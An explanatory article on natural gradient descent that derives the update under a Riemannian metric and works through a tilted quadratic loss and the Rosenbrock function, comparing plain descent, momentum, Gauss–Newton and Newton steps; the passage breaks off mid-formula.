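# Natural gradient descent: steepest descent under a Riemannian metric, and how it corrects skewed loss landscapes

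## How the steepest direction depends on the measure of distance

Natural gradient descent minimizes a function by adjusting its parameters. It works like gradient descent, the basic procedure for training neural networks, except that it multiplies the gradient by a matrix before each step. The choice of how to measure distance between two parameter settings determines this matrix. On many problems ordinary gradient descent zigzags slowly towards the minimum, and a good choice of matrix can straighten the path.

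### Parameters, loss and the gradient step

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers. A straight line fitted to data has two, a slope and an intercept, while a large language model has billions. We write the parameters as a column vector θ. The loss L(θ) is a number that measures how badly the model performs at θ, for example the average squared error of its predictions. Training is the search for a θ that makes L small.

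The gradient ∇L(θ) is the column of partial derivatives of the loss. Its first entry is the rate at which the loss changes when θ₁ alone increases, and so on down the column. For a small change d in the parameters,

L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)ᵀd.

The right-hand side is the linearised loss. Gradient descent repeats the update

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where the positive number η is the step size, or learning rate. Nielsen (2020), in *A note on the natural gradient*, traces the method to Cauchy in 1847.

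Textbooks describe −∇L as the direction of steepest descent. Because the linearised loss keeps falling as the step d gets longer, directions can be compared only using steps of equal length. The steepest direction is therefore the one that reduces the loss most per unit of distance. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) points out that the usual choice of −∇L depends on measuring distance with the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes.

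The steepest direction can change with the measure of distance even when the loss and its gradient stay the same. Suppose the gradient at the current point is (2, 1). A short step along −(2, 1) reduces the loss by about 2.24 per unit of Euclidean distance, more than a step in any other direction. A step along −(0.5, 1) reduces it by only 1.79. Now suppose that a change in θ₁ alters the model's predictions twice as much as an equal change in θ₂, so we count distance along θ₁ double. The squared length of a step (d₁, d₂) is then 4d₁² + d₂². By this measure, a step along −(2, 1) reduces the loss by about 1.21 per unit of distance, while a step along −(0.5, 1) reduces it by about 1.41, the most of any direction.

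### Two derivations of the update

The measure of distance in the example belongs to a large family. Each member is defined by a symmetric matrix G that is positive definite, meaning that dᵀGd is positive whenever d is not zero. The squared length of a step d is then dᵀGd. Grosse (2021) calls G the metric matrix in *Chapter 3* of a set of lecture notes on neural network training. In the example, G has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When parameters interact, G has nonzero off-diagonal entries. If G₁₂ is positive, raising both parameters together counts as a longer move than raising one and lowering the other by the same amounts.

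Write g for ∇L(θ). The first derivation fixes the length of the step and looks for the direction that lowers the linearised loss most:

minimise gᵀd subject to dᵀGd = ε².

With two parameters, the allowed steps form an ellipse around the current point. At the best point on the ellipse, no small slide along the curve can lower gᵀd any further, which means that the gradient of gᵀd and the gradient of dᵀGd (both taken with respect to d) must lie along the same line. The first of these is g and the second is 2Gd. So Gd = −cg for some number c, and c must be positive because the step goes downhill. Since G is positive definite it has an inverse, and d = −cG⁻¹g. Putting this into the constraint gives c²gᵀG⁻¹g = ε², and hence

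d = −ε G⁻¹g / √(gᵀG⁻¹g).

The direction of steepest descent under the metric G is −G⁻¹∇L. Martens gives the same formula for a general positive-definite matrix, taking the limit as the step length ε shrinks to zero and the linear approximation to the loss becomes exact.

The second derivation drops the fixed length and charges a price for distance:

minimise gᵀd + dᵀGd/(2η).

Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives g + Gd/η = 0, so

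d = −ηG⁻¹∇L(θ).

This is the full natural gradient update, including the step size. Grosse derives it more generally, starting from any smooth measure of dissimilarity between the new and old parameters that is smallest when they are equal. For a small step d, the measure's leading term is ½dᵀGd, where G is its matrix of second derivatives. G can therefore serve as the metric matrix if it is positive definite.

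The two derivations give the same direction, and the same length if ε = η√(gᵀG⁻¹g). Over a whole run, fixing ε makes every step the same length, so the procedure overshoots once it comes within ε of the minimum, whereas fixing η lets the steps shrink as the gradient shrinks. Grosse notes that the two formulations are also equivalent without linearising the loss when it is convex (bowl-shaped), in that a solution of one solves the other for some weight on the distance penalty.

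If G is the identity matrix I, then dᵀGd is the ordinary sum of squares and the update becomes −η∇L, which is plain gradient descent. If G is a multiple of I, only the effective step size changes, so G affects the update's direction only through the shape of the ellipse. The update moves less far along directions in which G assigns steps a greater length.

G⁻¹ is a preconditioner, a matrix that multiplies the gradient before a step. Any positive-definite G gives a downhill direction, because the update changes the linearised loss by −ηgᵀG⁻¹g, which is negative unless the gradient is zero. Sohl-Dickstein (2012) concludes from this, in *The Natural Gradient by Analogy to Signal Whitening*, that a wrong matrix gives a suboptimal path, but so does the plain gradient, and an educated guess rarely makes things worse. This is a judgement from experience, and a badly chosen G can slow descent as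 much as a good one speeds it up.

Some useful measures of distance have no metric matrix. *Modular Duality in Deep Learning* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) extends the second derivation to an arbitrary norm. If the length of a step is its largest absolute entry, the best step changes every parameter by the same amount and keeps only the signs of the gradient. If the length is the sum of the absolute entries, as in the lecture slides *Unconstrained minimization*, the best step changes only the parameter with the largest partial derivative in absolute value. Unlike Grosse, Bernstein and Newhouse treat the penalty as a stand-in for the terms that the linearised loss leaves out, so a good norm is large in directions where the loss curves sharply.

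### The same step in stretched coordinates

For a constant G there is another way to arrive at the update, which needs no new kind of descent. Let G^(1/2) be the symmetric positive-definite matrix that gives G when multiplied by itself, and define new parameters

φ = G^(1/2)θ.

A step d in θ becomes G^(1/2)d in φ. Its squared Euclidean length in φ is dᵀG^(1/2)G^(1/2)d = dᵀGd, so Euclidean distance in φ equals the distance that G assigns in θ. Sohl-Dickstein, who gives this derivation, compares the change of variables to whitening, a standard signal-processing operation that rescales and decorrelates a set of signals.

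Now run plain gradient descent on φ. By the chain rule the gradient with respect to φ is G^(-1/2)∇L, where G^(-1/2) is the inverse of G^(1/2). The step is therefore −ηG^(-1/2)∇L. To express it in the old parameters, multiply by G^(-1/2) once more:

d = G^(-1/2)(−ηG^(-1/2)∇L) = −ηG⁻¹∇L.

Natural gradient descent with a constant metric is plain gradient descent in better coordinates.

In the earlier example, distance along θ₁ counts double, so the steps of length ε form an ellipse half as wide as it is tall. The linearised loss is constant along parallel lines perpendicular to the gradient (2, 1). The best step ends at the point where the lowest-loss line that still reaches the ellipse touches it. This point lies in the direction −(0.5, 1), which is closer to the ellipse's long axis than −(2, 1), the best direction if the steps formed a circle. Stretching the θ₁ axis by a factor of two turns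 the ellipse into a circle and tilts the lines of equal loss, so the gradient becomes (1, 1). The best step in the new coordinates is along −(1, 1), and undoing the stretch turns this into −(0.5, 1) again.

The slides *Unconstrained minimization* plot steepest descent on one function under two different ellipses and conclude that the choice of ellipse strongly affects speed. The coordinates φ are also useful in practice. Many optimisation routines search along a line for a good step size and need the true gradient of the function they minimise. Sohl-Dickstein warns that giving them G⁻¹∇L instead often causes trouble. Holding G fixed for a while and running the routine on φ avoids this, because the natural gradient in φ is the true gradient.

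### Why a gradient and a step are different kinds of object

Nielsen uses temperature to illustrate how gradient descent depends on coordinates. Suppose the only parameter is a temperature in degrees Celsius, and the loss rises by s for each degree. Plain gradient descent with step size η lowers the temperature by ηs degrees Celsius. In Fahrenheit the slope is s/1.8, because each degree is smaller, so the same rule with the same η lowers the temperature by ηs/1.8 degrees Fahrenheit. That is ηs/3.24 degrees Celsius, less than a third of the first step, even though the loss function and starting point are the same.

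A step is measured in units of the parameter, while a gradient is measured in loss per unit of the parameter. Switching to a smaller unit therefore increases the step's numerical value but decreases the gradient's. Gradient descent nevertheless uses a multiple of the gradient as the step. With a single parameter, adjusting the learning rate η can compensate for a change of unit. With one parameter in degrees and another in metres, no single η can compensate for independent changes to both units, so the direction of the step depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

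A metric removes this dependence. To keep the physical length of a temperature change the same, G in Fahrenheit must be the Celsius value divided by 3.24. Its inverse is then 3.24 times larger, which exactly makes up the shortfall. The mathematical engineer Shun-ichi Amari explains this in terms of tensors in *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces* (1996). The gradient is a covariant vector, the step is a contravariant one, and G⁻¹ converts the first into the second. Bernstein and Newhouse instead compare the plain update to a type error in programming, like adding a number to a piece of text, and say the code runs only because the gradient and the parameters are both lists of n numbers.

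The distinction is harder to overlook when the unknown is an entire function, as in many problems from physics. There the derivative is a linear functional, a rule that maps a proposed change to the first-order change in energy. *Metric-driven numerical methods* (2025) explains that this rule gives a direction only after one chooses an inner product, the equivalent of G. Different inner products give different directions. Ordinary vector calculus uses G = I, a choice most people never notice.

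### A metric that varies from point to point

So far G has been constant. A metric is Riemannian when G may depend on θ, so that the length of a step depends on where it starts. Longitude and latitude provide a familiar case. A degree of latitude covers about 111 kilometres everywhere. A degree of longitude covers the same distance at the equator and half of it at 60 degrees north. In units of 111 kilometres, G has diagonal entries 1 and 1 at the equator and ¼ and 1 at that latitude. The update keeps its form, with the matrix recomputed as the parameters move:

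θ ← θ − ηG(θ)⁻¹∇L(θ).

When the metric G varies with the parameters, a change of coordinates can make it the identity only locally. No flat map shows every distance on the globe correctly, and Sohl-Dickstein observes that most learning problems similarly have no parameterization that makes the metric the identity everywhere. If G changes slowly, treating it as constant for one step causes little error.

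On a curved space, the equivalent of a straight line is a curve, such as a great circle on the globe. Nielsen notes that following this curve exactly requires solving a system of differential equations. The natural gradient update approximates it to first order by moving in a straight line through the parameters. The result of a step is therefore exactly independent of the choice of parameters when the new parameters are a linear function of the old, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. For nonlinear changes, this independence holds only in the limit of very small steps.

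### Where the idea comes from, and what it leaves open

In 1967 Amari proposed training a model by adjusting its parameters after each example, and showed that the gradient in this rule could be multiplied by a matrix. Looking back in the 1996 paper, he writes that this "works well for any positive-definite matrix". The same paper gives a geometric reason for choosing the inverse of the metric as that matrix. Its first lemma is that in a Riemannian space with metric G, the steepest descent direction of a function L is −G⁻¹∇L. Amari calls G⁻¹∇L the natural gradient.

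Later work usually cites Amari's *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (1998), which argues that when a parameter space has a certain underlying structure, the natural gradient represents the steepest direction and the ordinary gradient does not. The paper also proves a statistical optimality result, Fisher efficiency, when G is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small parameter change alters a model's probability distribution.

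The geometric argument doesn't show that the steepest direction is a good one to follow. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) describes steepest descent as a local, greedy criterion that may not be optimal from a global perspective. Martens objects that the geometric argument for the natural gradient concerns infinitely small steps, and gives no obvious reason why a finite step should make more progress than a plain gradient step with a well-chosen η. He prefers to judge G by how well it approximates the curvature of the loss, since that determines how far a step can safely go.

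The form of the update cannot settle the matter either, because it excludes almost nothing. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, show that a wide class of learning rules, those that improve a scalar measure of performance over a given period, amount to a positive-definite matrix times a negative gradient. For a single step the reason is elementary. Take any d that goes downhill, so that gᵀd is negative, and form the matrix

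M = ddᵀ/(−gᵀd) + I − ggᵀ/(gᵀg).

This matrix M is symmetric and positive definite, and multiplying −g by it gives d. Every downhill step is therefore a natural gradient step for the metric G = M⁻¹. Calling a method natural gradient descent is informative only if G is defined independently of the step.

Sohl-Dickstein says there is no uniquely correct choice of G. It might come from the curvature of the loss, or from how far a parameter change moves the model's outputs. G also has to be practical to compute. For a model with a million parameters, the full matrix has a trillion entries, so one must also decide how much of it to compute.

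## A stretched, tilted quadratic loss

The effect of the metric is easiest to see on a loss with two parameters and constant curvature:

L(θ) = ½θᵀHθ, with H = [[50.5, 49.5], [49.5, 50.5]].

Written out, this is 25.25θ₁² + 49.5θ₁θ₂ + 25.25θ₂². The minimum is at (0, 0), where the loss is zero. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For a quadratic loss, H is the same everywhere, so simple algebra gives the exact number of steps each method needs.

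A loss like this arises when two parameters have nearly the same effect on a model's predictions. Suppose a model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and the inputs x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.98. Raising both parameters changes the predictions a great deal, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount hardly changes them. *Correlations Are Ruining Your Gradient Descent* (Offergeld and Ahmad, 2024) illustrates a regression problem of this kind, in which the gradient step does not point straight at the minimum and training takes a detour.

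### Where the gradient points

Multiplying H by (1, 1) gives (100, 100), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1) back. Vectors that a matrix stretches without turning are its eigenvectors, and the stretching factors are its eigenvalues. Here the eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss: 100 along one diagonal and 1 along the other. Any point can therefore take the form θ = a(1, 1) + b(1, −1), and in these terms the loss is

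L = 100a² + b².

The curves of equal loss are ellipses ten times as long as they are wide, with the long axis along (1, −1), so the landscape is a narrow valley at 45° to the parameter axes. Its condition number κ, the largest curvature divided by the smallest, is 100. The textbook chapter *Unconstrained minimization* describes κ geometrically as the square of the ratio of the ellipse's greatest width to its smallest.

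At the starting point θ = (2, 0), a and b are both 1, so they contribute equally to the distance from the minimum. But a contributes 100 of the total loss of 101, and b contributes only 1. The gradient is Hθ = (101, 99), which is almost entirely along (1, 1). The minimum lies in the direction (−1, 0), about 44° from the direction of plain gradient descent's first step.

### How the steepest curvature limits every step

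A plain gradient step with step size η changes a and b separately:

a ← (1 − 100η)a, b ← (1 − η)b.

If η is above 0.02, the factor 1 − 100η is below −1, and a grows in magnitude at every step. The high curvature across the valley therefore limits η to 0.02, so b can shrink by at most 2% per step. The best fixed step size makes the two factors equal in magnitude. Setting 100η − 1 = 1 − η gives η = 2/101, about 0.0198, and both coordinates then shrink to 99/101 of their previous size at each step. The online article *Why Momentum Really Works* derives the general result that the best step size is 2 divided by the sum of the largest and smallest curvatures, and that the error is then multiplied by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) per step.

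With this step size, each step flips the sign of a but not of b, so the path crosses the valley every time. The first three steps go from (2, 0) to (0, −1.96), (1.92, 0) and (0, −1.88). After k steps the distance to the minimum is 2(99/101)ᵏ. Reducing the distance by a factor of 1,000 takes 346 steps from any starting point, because both coordinates shrink at the same rate. The full zigzag is about 141 units long, although the minimum is only two units from the start.

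Descent is slow even without the zigzag, which disappears at η = 0.01. The first step then sets a to zero and lands at (0.99, −0.99), on the valley floor, and the loss falls from 101 to 0.98. Each later step covers only 1% of the remaining distance, so the thousandfold reduction takes 653 steps in total. *Why Momentum Really Works* describes the same general pattern of rapid early progress in directions of high curvature and slow progress in the others. A falling loss can therefore be a poor guide to how far the parameters are from the minimum.

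Searching for the best η at every step helps only from some starting points. From (2, 0), an exact search along each gradient direction cuts the distance a thousandfold in four steps. From (1.01, −0.99), the search picks η = 2/101 every time, and the same reduction takes the full 346 steps. *Unconstrained minimization* plots a similar zigzag for a quadratic with κ = 10 and proves a bound, roughly proportional to κ, on the number of steps exact search needs. With the best fixed step size, a thousandfold reduction takes about 3.5κ steps when κ is large.

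### The matching metric and the general rule

When G = H, the update multiplies the gradient (101, 99) by H⁻¹ = [[0.505, −0.495], [−0.495, 0.505]], which gives (2, 0). With η = 1, a single step moves θ from (2, 0) to the minimum. The same holds from any starting point, because θ − H⁻¹Hθ = 0.

This is Newton's method, and the slides *Unconstrained minimization* describe its step as the steepest descent direction when the Hessian defines length. The natural gradient step d minimises gᵀd + dᵀGd/(2η), where g is the gradient. With G = H and η = 1, this expression equals the exact change in the quadratic loss, so the step reaches the minimum.

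Computing H⁻¹g for the single exact step means solving a system of linear equations, which takes about n³/3 multiplications for n parameters. Computing the gradient of a quadratic takes about n². At κ = 100, the exact step therefore takes fewer multiplications than 346 plain steps up to roughly a thousand parameters, and more beyond that.

Other choices of G fall between plain descent and Newton's method, or do worse than both. The update is θ ← θ − ηG⁻¹Hθ, which is plain descent in the stretched coordinates φ = G^(1/2)θ on a quadratic with Hessian G^(-1/2)HG^(-1/2). This matrix has the same eigenvalues as G⁻¹H, so the earlier formulas still apply, with distance now measured by G. The speed of descent depends on the condition number of G⁻¹H, whose eigenvalues give the curvature per unit of squared length under G. A good metric makes these eigenvalues nearly equal. G need not match the overall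 scale of the curvature, because η can correct for that.

| Metric G | κ of G⁻¹H | Factor per step at the best η | Steps for a thousandfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (plain descent) | 100 | 99/101 | 346 |
| Diagonal of H | 100 | 99/101 | 346 |
| H^(1/2) | 10 | 9/11 | 35 |
| H | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| H⁻¹ | 10,000 | 9,999/10,001 | 34,539 |

The last row uses a deliberately wrong metric. It assigns short lengths to the directions of high curvature, which makes descent a hundred times slower even though every small enough step still goes downhill. Moderate errors in the metric slow descent much less. If G gives squared lengths within a factor of two of those given by H in every direction, then κ is at most 4, and 14 steps are enough to cut the distance, as measured by G, a thousandfold.

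### Rescaling each parameter

The least computationally demanding way to use curvature is to keep only the diagonal of H and divide each partial derivative by the corresponding entry. This needs n numbers instead of n². The optimiser Adam also scales each parameter's step separately, but it bases the scale on past gradients.

Dividing by the diagonal doesn't help on this loss, because both of its entries are 50.5 and the division only changes the step size. The best η becomes exactly 1, which moves each parameter to the value that would be best if the other stayed where it was. At (2, 0), the best value of θ₁ is 0 when θ₂ = 0, and the best value of θ₂ is −1.96 when θ₁ = 2. Making both moves at once leads to (0, −1.96), the first corner of the zigzag.

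No other diagonal matrix does better. Let G have diagonal entries p and q. For a two-by-two matrix with positive eigenvalues, κ increases with the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by their product. For G⁻¹H this ratio is

25.5025(p + q)²/(pq),

which is smallest when p = q, and that is plain gradient descent again.

The failure comes from the 45° tilt. If the valley ran along a parameter axis, H would be diagonal, and dividing the gradient by its diagonal entries would give the exact Newton step. With a tilt of 10°, rescaling by the diagonal of H still reduces κ from 100 to about 13. So diagonal rescaling can correct differences in scale between parameters, but not a valley that results from two parameters trading off against each other.

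### Going halfway with a square root

The metric H^(1/2) is the matrix [[5.5, 4.5], [4.5, 5.5]], with eigenvalues 10 and 1. It partially corrects the stretch, reducing κ from 100 to its square root, 10. Partial corrections like this are used in practice. For example, the optimiser Shampoo uses matrix roots.

Multiplying the gradient (101, 99) by the inverse of H^(1/2) gives (11, 9). This direction is still 39° away from the line to the minimum, compared with 44° for the plain gradient. The best η is 2/11, and the first step goes to (0, −1.64), so the path still zigzags between the axes. But the angle of the first step is a poor guide to speed, which depends on the fraction of the error that remains after each step. That fraction has fallen from 0.98 to 0.82, so the path needs 35 steps instead of 346.

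### Momentum as a competitor

Momentum reaches a similar speed without any matrix. It replaces the gradient by a decaying sum z of past gradients:

z ← βz + ∇L(θ), θ ← θ − ηz,

where β lies between 0 and 1, and z starts at zero. Gradients across the valley keep changing sign and partly cancel in the sum, while those along the floor accumulate. According to *Why Momentum Really Works*, the best settings for a quadratic give a long-run factor of (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) per step. For this loss they are η = 4/121, about 0.033, and β = 81/121, about 0.67. The factor is 9/11, the same as for H^(1/2). The step size is well above 0.02, which is possible because momentum raises the stability limit.

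The factor alone suggests 35 steps, but the actual number from (2, 0) is 56. At the best settings, the coordinates after k steps are

a = (−9/11)ᵏ(1 + 20k/11), b = (9/11)ᵏ(1 + 2k/11).

The terms in brackets grow with k, and at first this growth dominates, so the distance to the minimum rises from 2 to about 5.4 over the first four steps before it begins to fall. According to the article, these settings give the fastest rate in the long run, but not necessarily the fastest convergence. Hagedorn and Jarre (2022) also use two-parameter examples in *Iteration Complexity of Fixed-Step Methods by Nesterov and Polyak* to show that the distance need not fall steadily, and they derive an explicit bound on the number of steps that accounts for this.

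At κ = 100, momentum is a serious alternative to a metric. It requires one extra vector of memory and almost no extra computation, although choosing the best settings depends on knowing the largest and smallest curvatures. Its disadvantage relative to the metric is clearer on more stretched problems. At κ = 1,000,000, a thousandfold reduction takes about 3.5 million steps with plain descent, about 3,500 with momentum as implied by its long-run factor, and still one with the matching metric.

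*Why Momentum Really Works* also reports Nesterov's lower bound, which in a narrow technical sense makes momentum optimal among methods that build their steps from past gradients. The bound applies to problems with many parameters. With only two parameters, the conjugate gradient method, which chooses η and β anew at each step, reaches the minimum of any such quadratic in two steps. Momentum and a metric can also be combined, and then the square root applies to the condition number of G⁻¹H.

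### Every downhill direction is steepest under some metric

The success of G = H does not answer Martens's objection that it is not obvious why a step should make more progress because it is steepest. The objection is strong because every downhill direction is steepest under some metric.

The proof uses the matrix M given earlier. For a step along −v, where gᵀv > 0, it is

M = vvᵀ/(vᵀg) + I − ggᵀ/(gᵀg).

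Multiplying M by g gives v + g − g, which is v. It remains to show that M is positive definite. For any nonzero vector x,

xᵀMx = (vᵀx)²/(vᵀg) + [xᵀx − (gᵀx)²/(gᵀg)].

The bracket is the squared length of the part of x perpendicular to g, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if x = cg for some number c. In that case the first term equals c²vᵀg, which is positive. So xᵀMx is always positive, which makes the inverse of M a valid metric G. The steepest descent direction under G is −G⁻¹g = −Mg = −v.

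From (2, 0), the direction (−1, 1) is a bad one because it runs along the wall of the valley, parallel to the floor. It is downhill, since its negative v = (1, −1) gives gᵀv = 2 > 0, but following it lowers the loss only from 101 to 100 at best. By the theorem, it is still the steepest direction under some metric.

Such a metric has to be very lopsided. Shoji and colleagues prove that among all metrics that make −v steepest, the smallest possible condition number is

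(1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|),

where ψ is the angle between v and the gradient. For the bad direction ψ is about 89.4°, and the condition number is at least 40,000. For the direct path to the minimum ψ is about 44.4°, and a condition number of 5.7 is enough. The formula measures how far a step departs from the plain gradient. It can't separate good departures from bad ones, since a useful step may also lie at a large angle to the gradient.

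### Two readings of the theorem

Shoji and colleagues regard the result as unifying. Mathematicians had already proved versions of it for systems that change continuously in time. Shoji and colleagues extend it to discrete steps, random updates, and rules that sometimes raise the loss but lower it over a longer window. In the last case, the loss averaged over the window replaces L. For finite steps on a non-convex loss, their proof also requires a small enough step size.

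One of their examples is feedback alignment, a training method that sends error signals backwards through fixed random weights instead of the network's own weights. They trained a small network this way to recognise handwritten digits and computed the metric that relates its updates to the true gradient. They think the theorem also covers biological learning and supports the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning.

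Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, had earlier treated the same freedom as a problem. Many theories in neuroscience propose that some quantity in the brain, such as the strength of a connection, changes by steepest descent on a cost, but the cost alone does not determine the path. Surace and colleagues compare two published models of how a neuron adjusts its own response. Both minimise the same cost, but they predict different dynamics because the 2007 model uses the Euclidean metric and the 2013 model uses the Fisher information matrix. With n parameters, a metric involves n(n + 1)/2 freely chosen functions, so Surace and colleagues question the predictive power of such theories unless something strongly constrains the metric. They suggest fixing it in advance on biological grounds, for example by the energy needed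 to change each quantity.

The two papers are compatible, but the warning from Surace and colleagues is more useful for choosing an optimiser, because one can write down M only after choosing the step.

### Why matching the curvature makes the path direct

Many metrics give a direct path to the minimum from (2, 0), but a constant metric G gives one from every starting point only if it is a multiple of the curvature matrix H. If the step −G⁻¹Hθ points straight at the minimum from every θ, then G⁻¹Hθ is always a multiple of θ, so every vector is an eigenvector of G⁻¹H. Only multiples of the identity have this property, so G must be a multiple of H.

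Martens also uses curvature to explain the speed of natural gradient descent. Each update G⁻¹g minimises a quadratic model of the loss whose curvature matrix is G/η. Plain descent does the same with a model whose curvature is 1/η in every direction. At the best fixed step size, 1/η is 50.5, halfway between the true curvatures of 100 and 1. This is too low across the valley, where the step overshoots, and far too high along the floor, where it falls short.

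Martens describes the safe choice of setting 1/η to the largest curvature, here 100, so that the model never underestimates how sharply the loss may rise. At (0.99, −0.99), on the valley floor, one step could remove the entire loss of 0.98, but the model with curvature 100 predicts that the best available step will reduce it by only 0.0098, or 1%. In Martens's view, natural gradient descent makes more progress because its model is more accurate and less conservative.

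On this loss, the model with G = H is exact at any distance, so the full step is safe. When the Hessian varies, a less conservative model is riskier because it may fit well at the current point but badly underestimate the curvature further along the step. Martens notes that Newton's method can then take huge steps that increase the loss, and that the remedies are to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix and to limit the step by damping.

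## A curved valley: the Rosenbrock function

The quadratic loss had the same curvature everywhere, so one constant matrix could straighten the path from any starting point. On most losses the curvature changes as the parameters move. The Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem for optimisation methods, shows what happens to the corrected step in that case. We write its two parameters as x₁ and x₂:

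h(x₁, x₂) = (1 − x₁)² + 100(x₂ − x₁²)².

The minimum is at (1, 1), where h is zero. The second term is large unless x₂ is close to x₁², so the low values of h lie in a narrow valley that follows the parabola x₂ = x₁². At the minimum, the curvature is about 1,002 across the valley and 0.4 along it, which gives a condition number of about 2,500. Near the minimum, plain gradient descent with the best fixed step size therefore takes roughly 8,700 steps to reduce the distance to the minimum a thousandfold. The valley bends, so the directions of high and low curvature change along it.

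### A simple loss behind a nonlinear map

Grosse splits the function into two parts. The first is a nonlinear map from the parameters to two outputs,

z = (1 − x₁, 10(x₂ − x₁²)),

and the second is the loss z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the origin in output space. Gradient descent on z itself would reach the origin in one step with η = ½. All of the difficulty comes from the map.

Neural network training has a similar structure. The weights correspond to x₁ and x₂, and the predictions to z. The loss is usually a simple convex function of the predictions, such as the squared error, but the predictions depend on the weights in a complicated way.

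The analogy to neural networks has limits. A network's loss is a sum over many training examples, and the map from weights to outputs is different for each one. The Rosenbrock map is also easy to invert, since x₁ = 1 − z₁ and x₂ = z₂/10 + (1 − z₁)², so one could run gradient descent on z and convert the result back into parameters, which Grosse calls cheating. For a network, there may be no weights that produce a given set of outputs, or there may be many, and finding them is hard. Even weights that fit the training outputs may predict badly on new data. The idea of taking steps in parameter space but measuring their length in output space does carry over to networks.

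### The pullback metric

A small parameter change d changes the outputs by approximately Jd, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs:

J = [[−1, 0], [−20x₁, 10]].

The squared length of the output change is (Jd)ᵀ(Jd) = dᵀJᵀJd. Measuring parameter changes by their effect on the outputs therefore means using the metric matrix

G = JᵀJ = [[1 + 400x₁², −200x₁], [−200x₁, 100]].

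Grosse calls this a pullback metric because it carries a measure of distance from the output space back to the parameters. If the output space has its own metric matrix G_z, the pullback metric is JᵀG_zJ. For a network, the metric is the average of this matrix over the training inputs.

Written out, the squared length of a step is

dᵀGd = d₁² + 100(d₂ − 2x₁d₁)².

The second term vanishes if the step runs parallel to the valley floor, whose slope is 2x₁, and grows quickly as the step deviates from that slope. At (0, 0) the short direction is horizontal, and G has diagonal entries 1 and 100 and zeros elsewhere. At (−1.2, 1) the short direction falls steeply to the right and G is [[577, 240], [240, 100]], so no constant matrix could describe both points.

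Bai, Rosenberg and Xu (2022) state in *A Geometric Understanding of Natural Gradient* that steepest descent in infinitely small steps under the pullback metric traces the same path as steepest descent on the set of outputs that the model can produce. This is generally false with the Euclidean metric on the parameters. Their result requires that every nonzero parameter change alters the outputs to first order, since otherwise some changes have length zero and G has no inverse. The Rosenbrock map meets this condition everywhere, because the determinant of J is always −10.

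### Two full steps to the minimum

The usual starting point for this function is (−1.2, 1). The outputs there are (2.2, −4.4), so h = 4.84 + 19.36 = 24.2. The plain descent direction −∇h is (215.6, 88), which is only about 22° from the straight line to the minimum. But the straight line leaves the valley and crosses high ground, and h is 101 at (0, 1).

The gradient of h is 2Jᵀz. With G = JᵀJ and η = ½, the natural gradient update therefore simplifies to

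d = −½G⁻¹∇h = −J⁻¹z = (2.2, −4.84).

This direction is 66° from the straight line to the minimum, but it nearly follows the valley floor. The full step goes to (1, −3.84), where h is about 2,343, almost a hundred times its starting value. The outputs there are (0, −48.4), and the next full step is (0, 4.84), which lands exactly on the minimum at (1, 1).

Two full steps reach the minimum from any starting point. The first output is linear in x₁ and doesn't depend on x₂, so the first step always sets x₁ to 1. With x₁ fixed, the second output is linear in x₂, so the second step sets that output to zero. Convergence in two steps is a lucky feature of this function. A method that requires the loss to fall at every step would reject the first step.

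Shortening the step helps little. Half the step leads to (−0.1, −1.42), where h is about 206, and a tenth leads to (−0.98, 0.516), where h is about 23.7. The best fraction, about 5.6%, lowers h only to 22.8, and any fraction above about 11% raises it.

### Why a long straight step goes wrong

With infinitely small steps, the parameters move at the rate −J⁻¹z. The outputs then move at J times this rate, which is −z, so they head straight for the origin. In parameter space the same path is a curve,

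x₂ = x₁² + 0.2x₁ − 0.2,

which runs slightly below the valley floor all the way to (1, 1).

The full step instead follows the tangent to this curve at the starting point. A straight parameter change d alters the second output by the amount J predicts, minus 10d₁². This extra term is about 0.5 for a tenth of the full step and 48.4 for the full step. The metric gives accurate distances only near the point where it was computed. Under the metric at (−1.2, 1), the full step has length 4.9, but the outputs actually move a distance of 44.

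According to Martens, the basic problem with natural gradient descent in practice is that a straight line in parameter space is generally curved in the space of the model's predictions. It may veer far from the target the natural gradient first pointed to. Taking tiny steps would avoid the problem but make training very slow.

The outputs move straight toward the origin only because two parameters can produce every pair of outputs. A model with more outputs than parameters can produce only outputs that lie on a surface within its output space. According to Bai and colleagues, the path then follows the part of the output gradient that lies along this surface.

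### Gauss–Newton and Newton steps

The step from (−1.2, 1) also has a derivation that doesn't mention distance. Replace the map by its linear approximation but keep the squared loss exact, and choose d to

minimise (z + Jd)ᵀ(z + Jd).

Setting the derivative to zero gives JᵀJd = −Jᵀz, which has the same solution d = (2.2, −4.84). This is the Gauss–Newton method, a classical procedure for fitting nonlinear models by least squares. Natural gradient descent with the pullback metric and η = ½ coincides with it. (If the loss carries a factor of ½, as it often does, the matching step size is 1.)

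Newton's method uses the true curvature of h, including the part that comes from the bending of the map. For the Rosenbrock function the Hessian is

H = 2JᵀJ + [[−40z₂, 0], [0, 0]].

The Gauss–Newton method drops the second matrix, whose only nonzero entry is 176 at the starting point. In the direction that is shortest under G, which runs along the valley, the Gauss–Newton model has a curvature of 0.3, while the true curvature is about 26. The model therefore underestimates how soon the loss will rise, so the step is far too long.

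Newton's first step is much better. It moves to (−1.18, 1.38), close to the valley floor, and lowers h to 4.7. But z₂ is almost zero there, so the two methods take nearly the same step from that point. Newton's second step therefore overshoots to (0.76, −3.18), where h is about 1,412. Newton's method needs five steps to come within 0.0001 of the minimum.

Its more serious weakness is negative curvature. The determinant of H is

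400 − 80,000(x₂ − x₁²),

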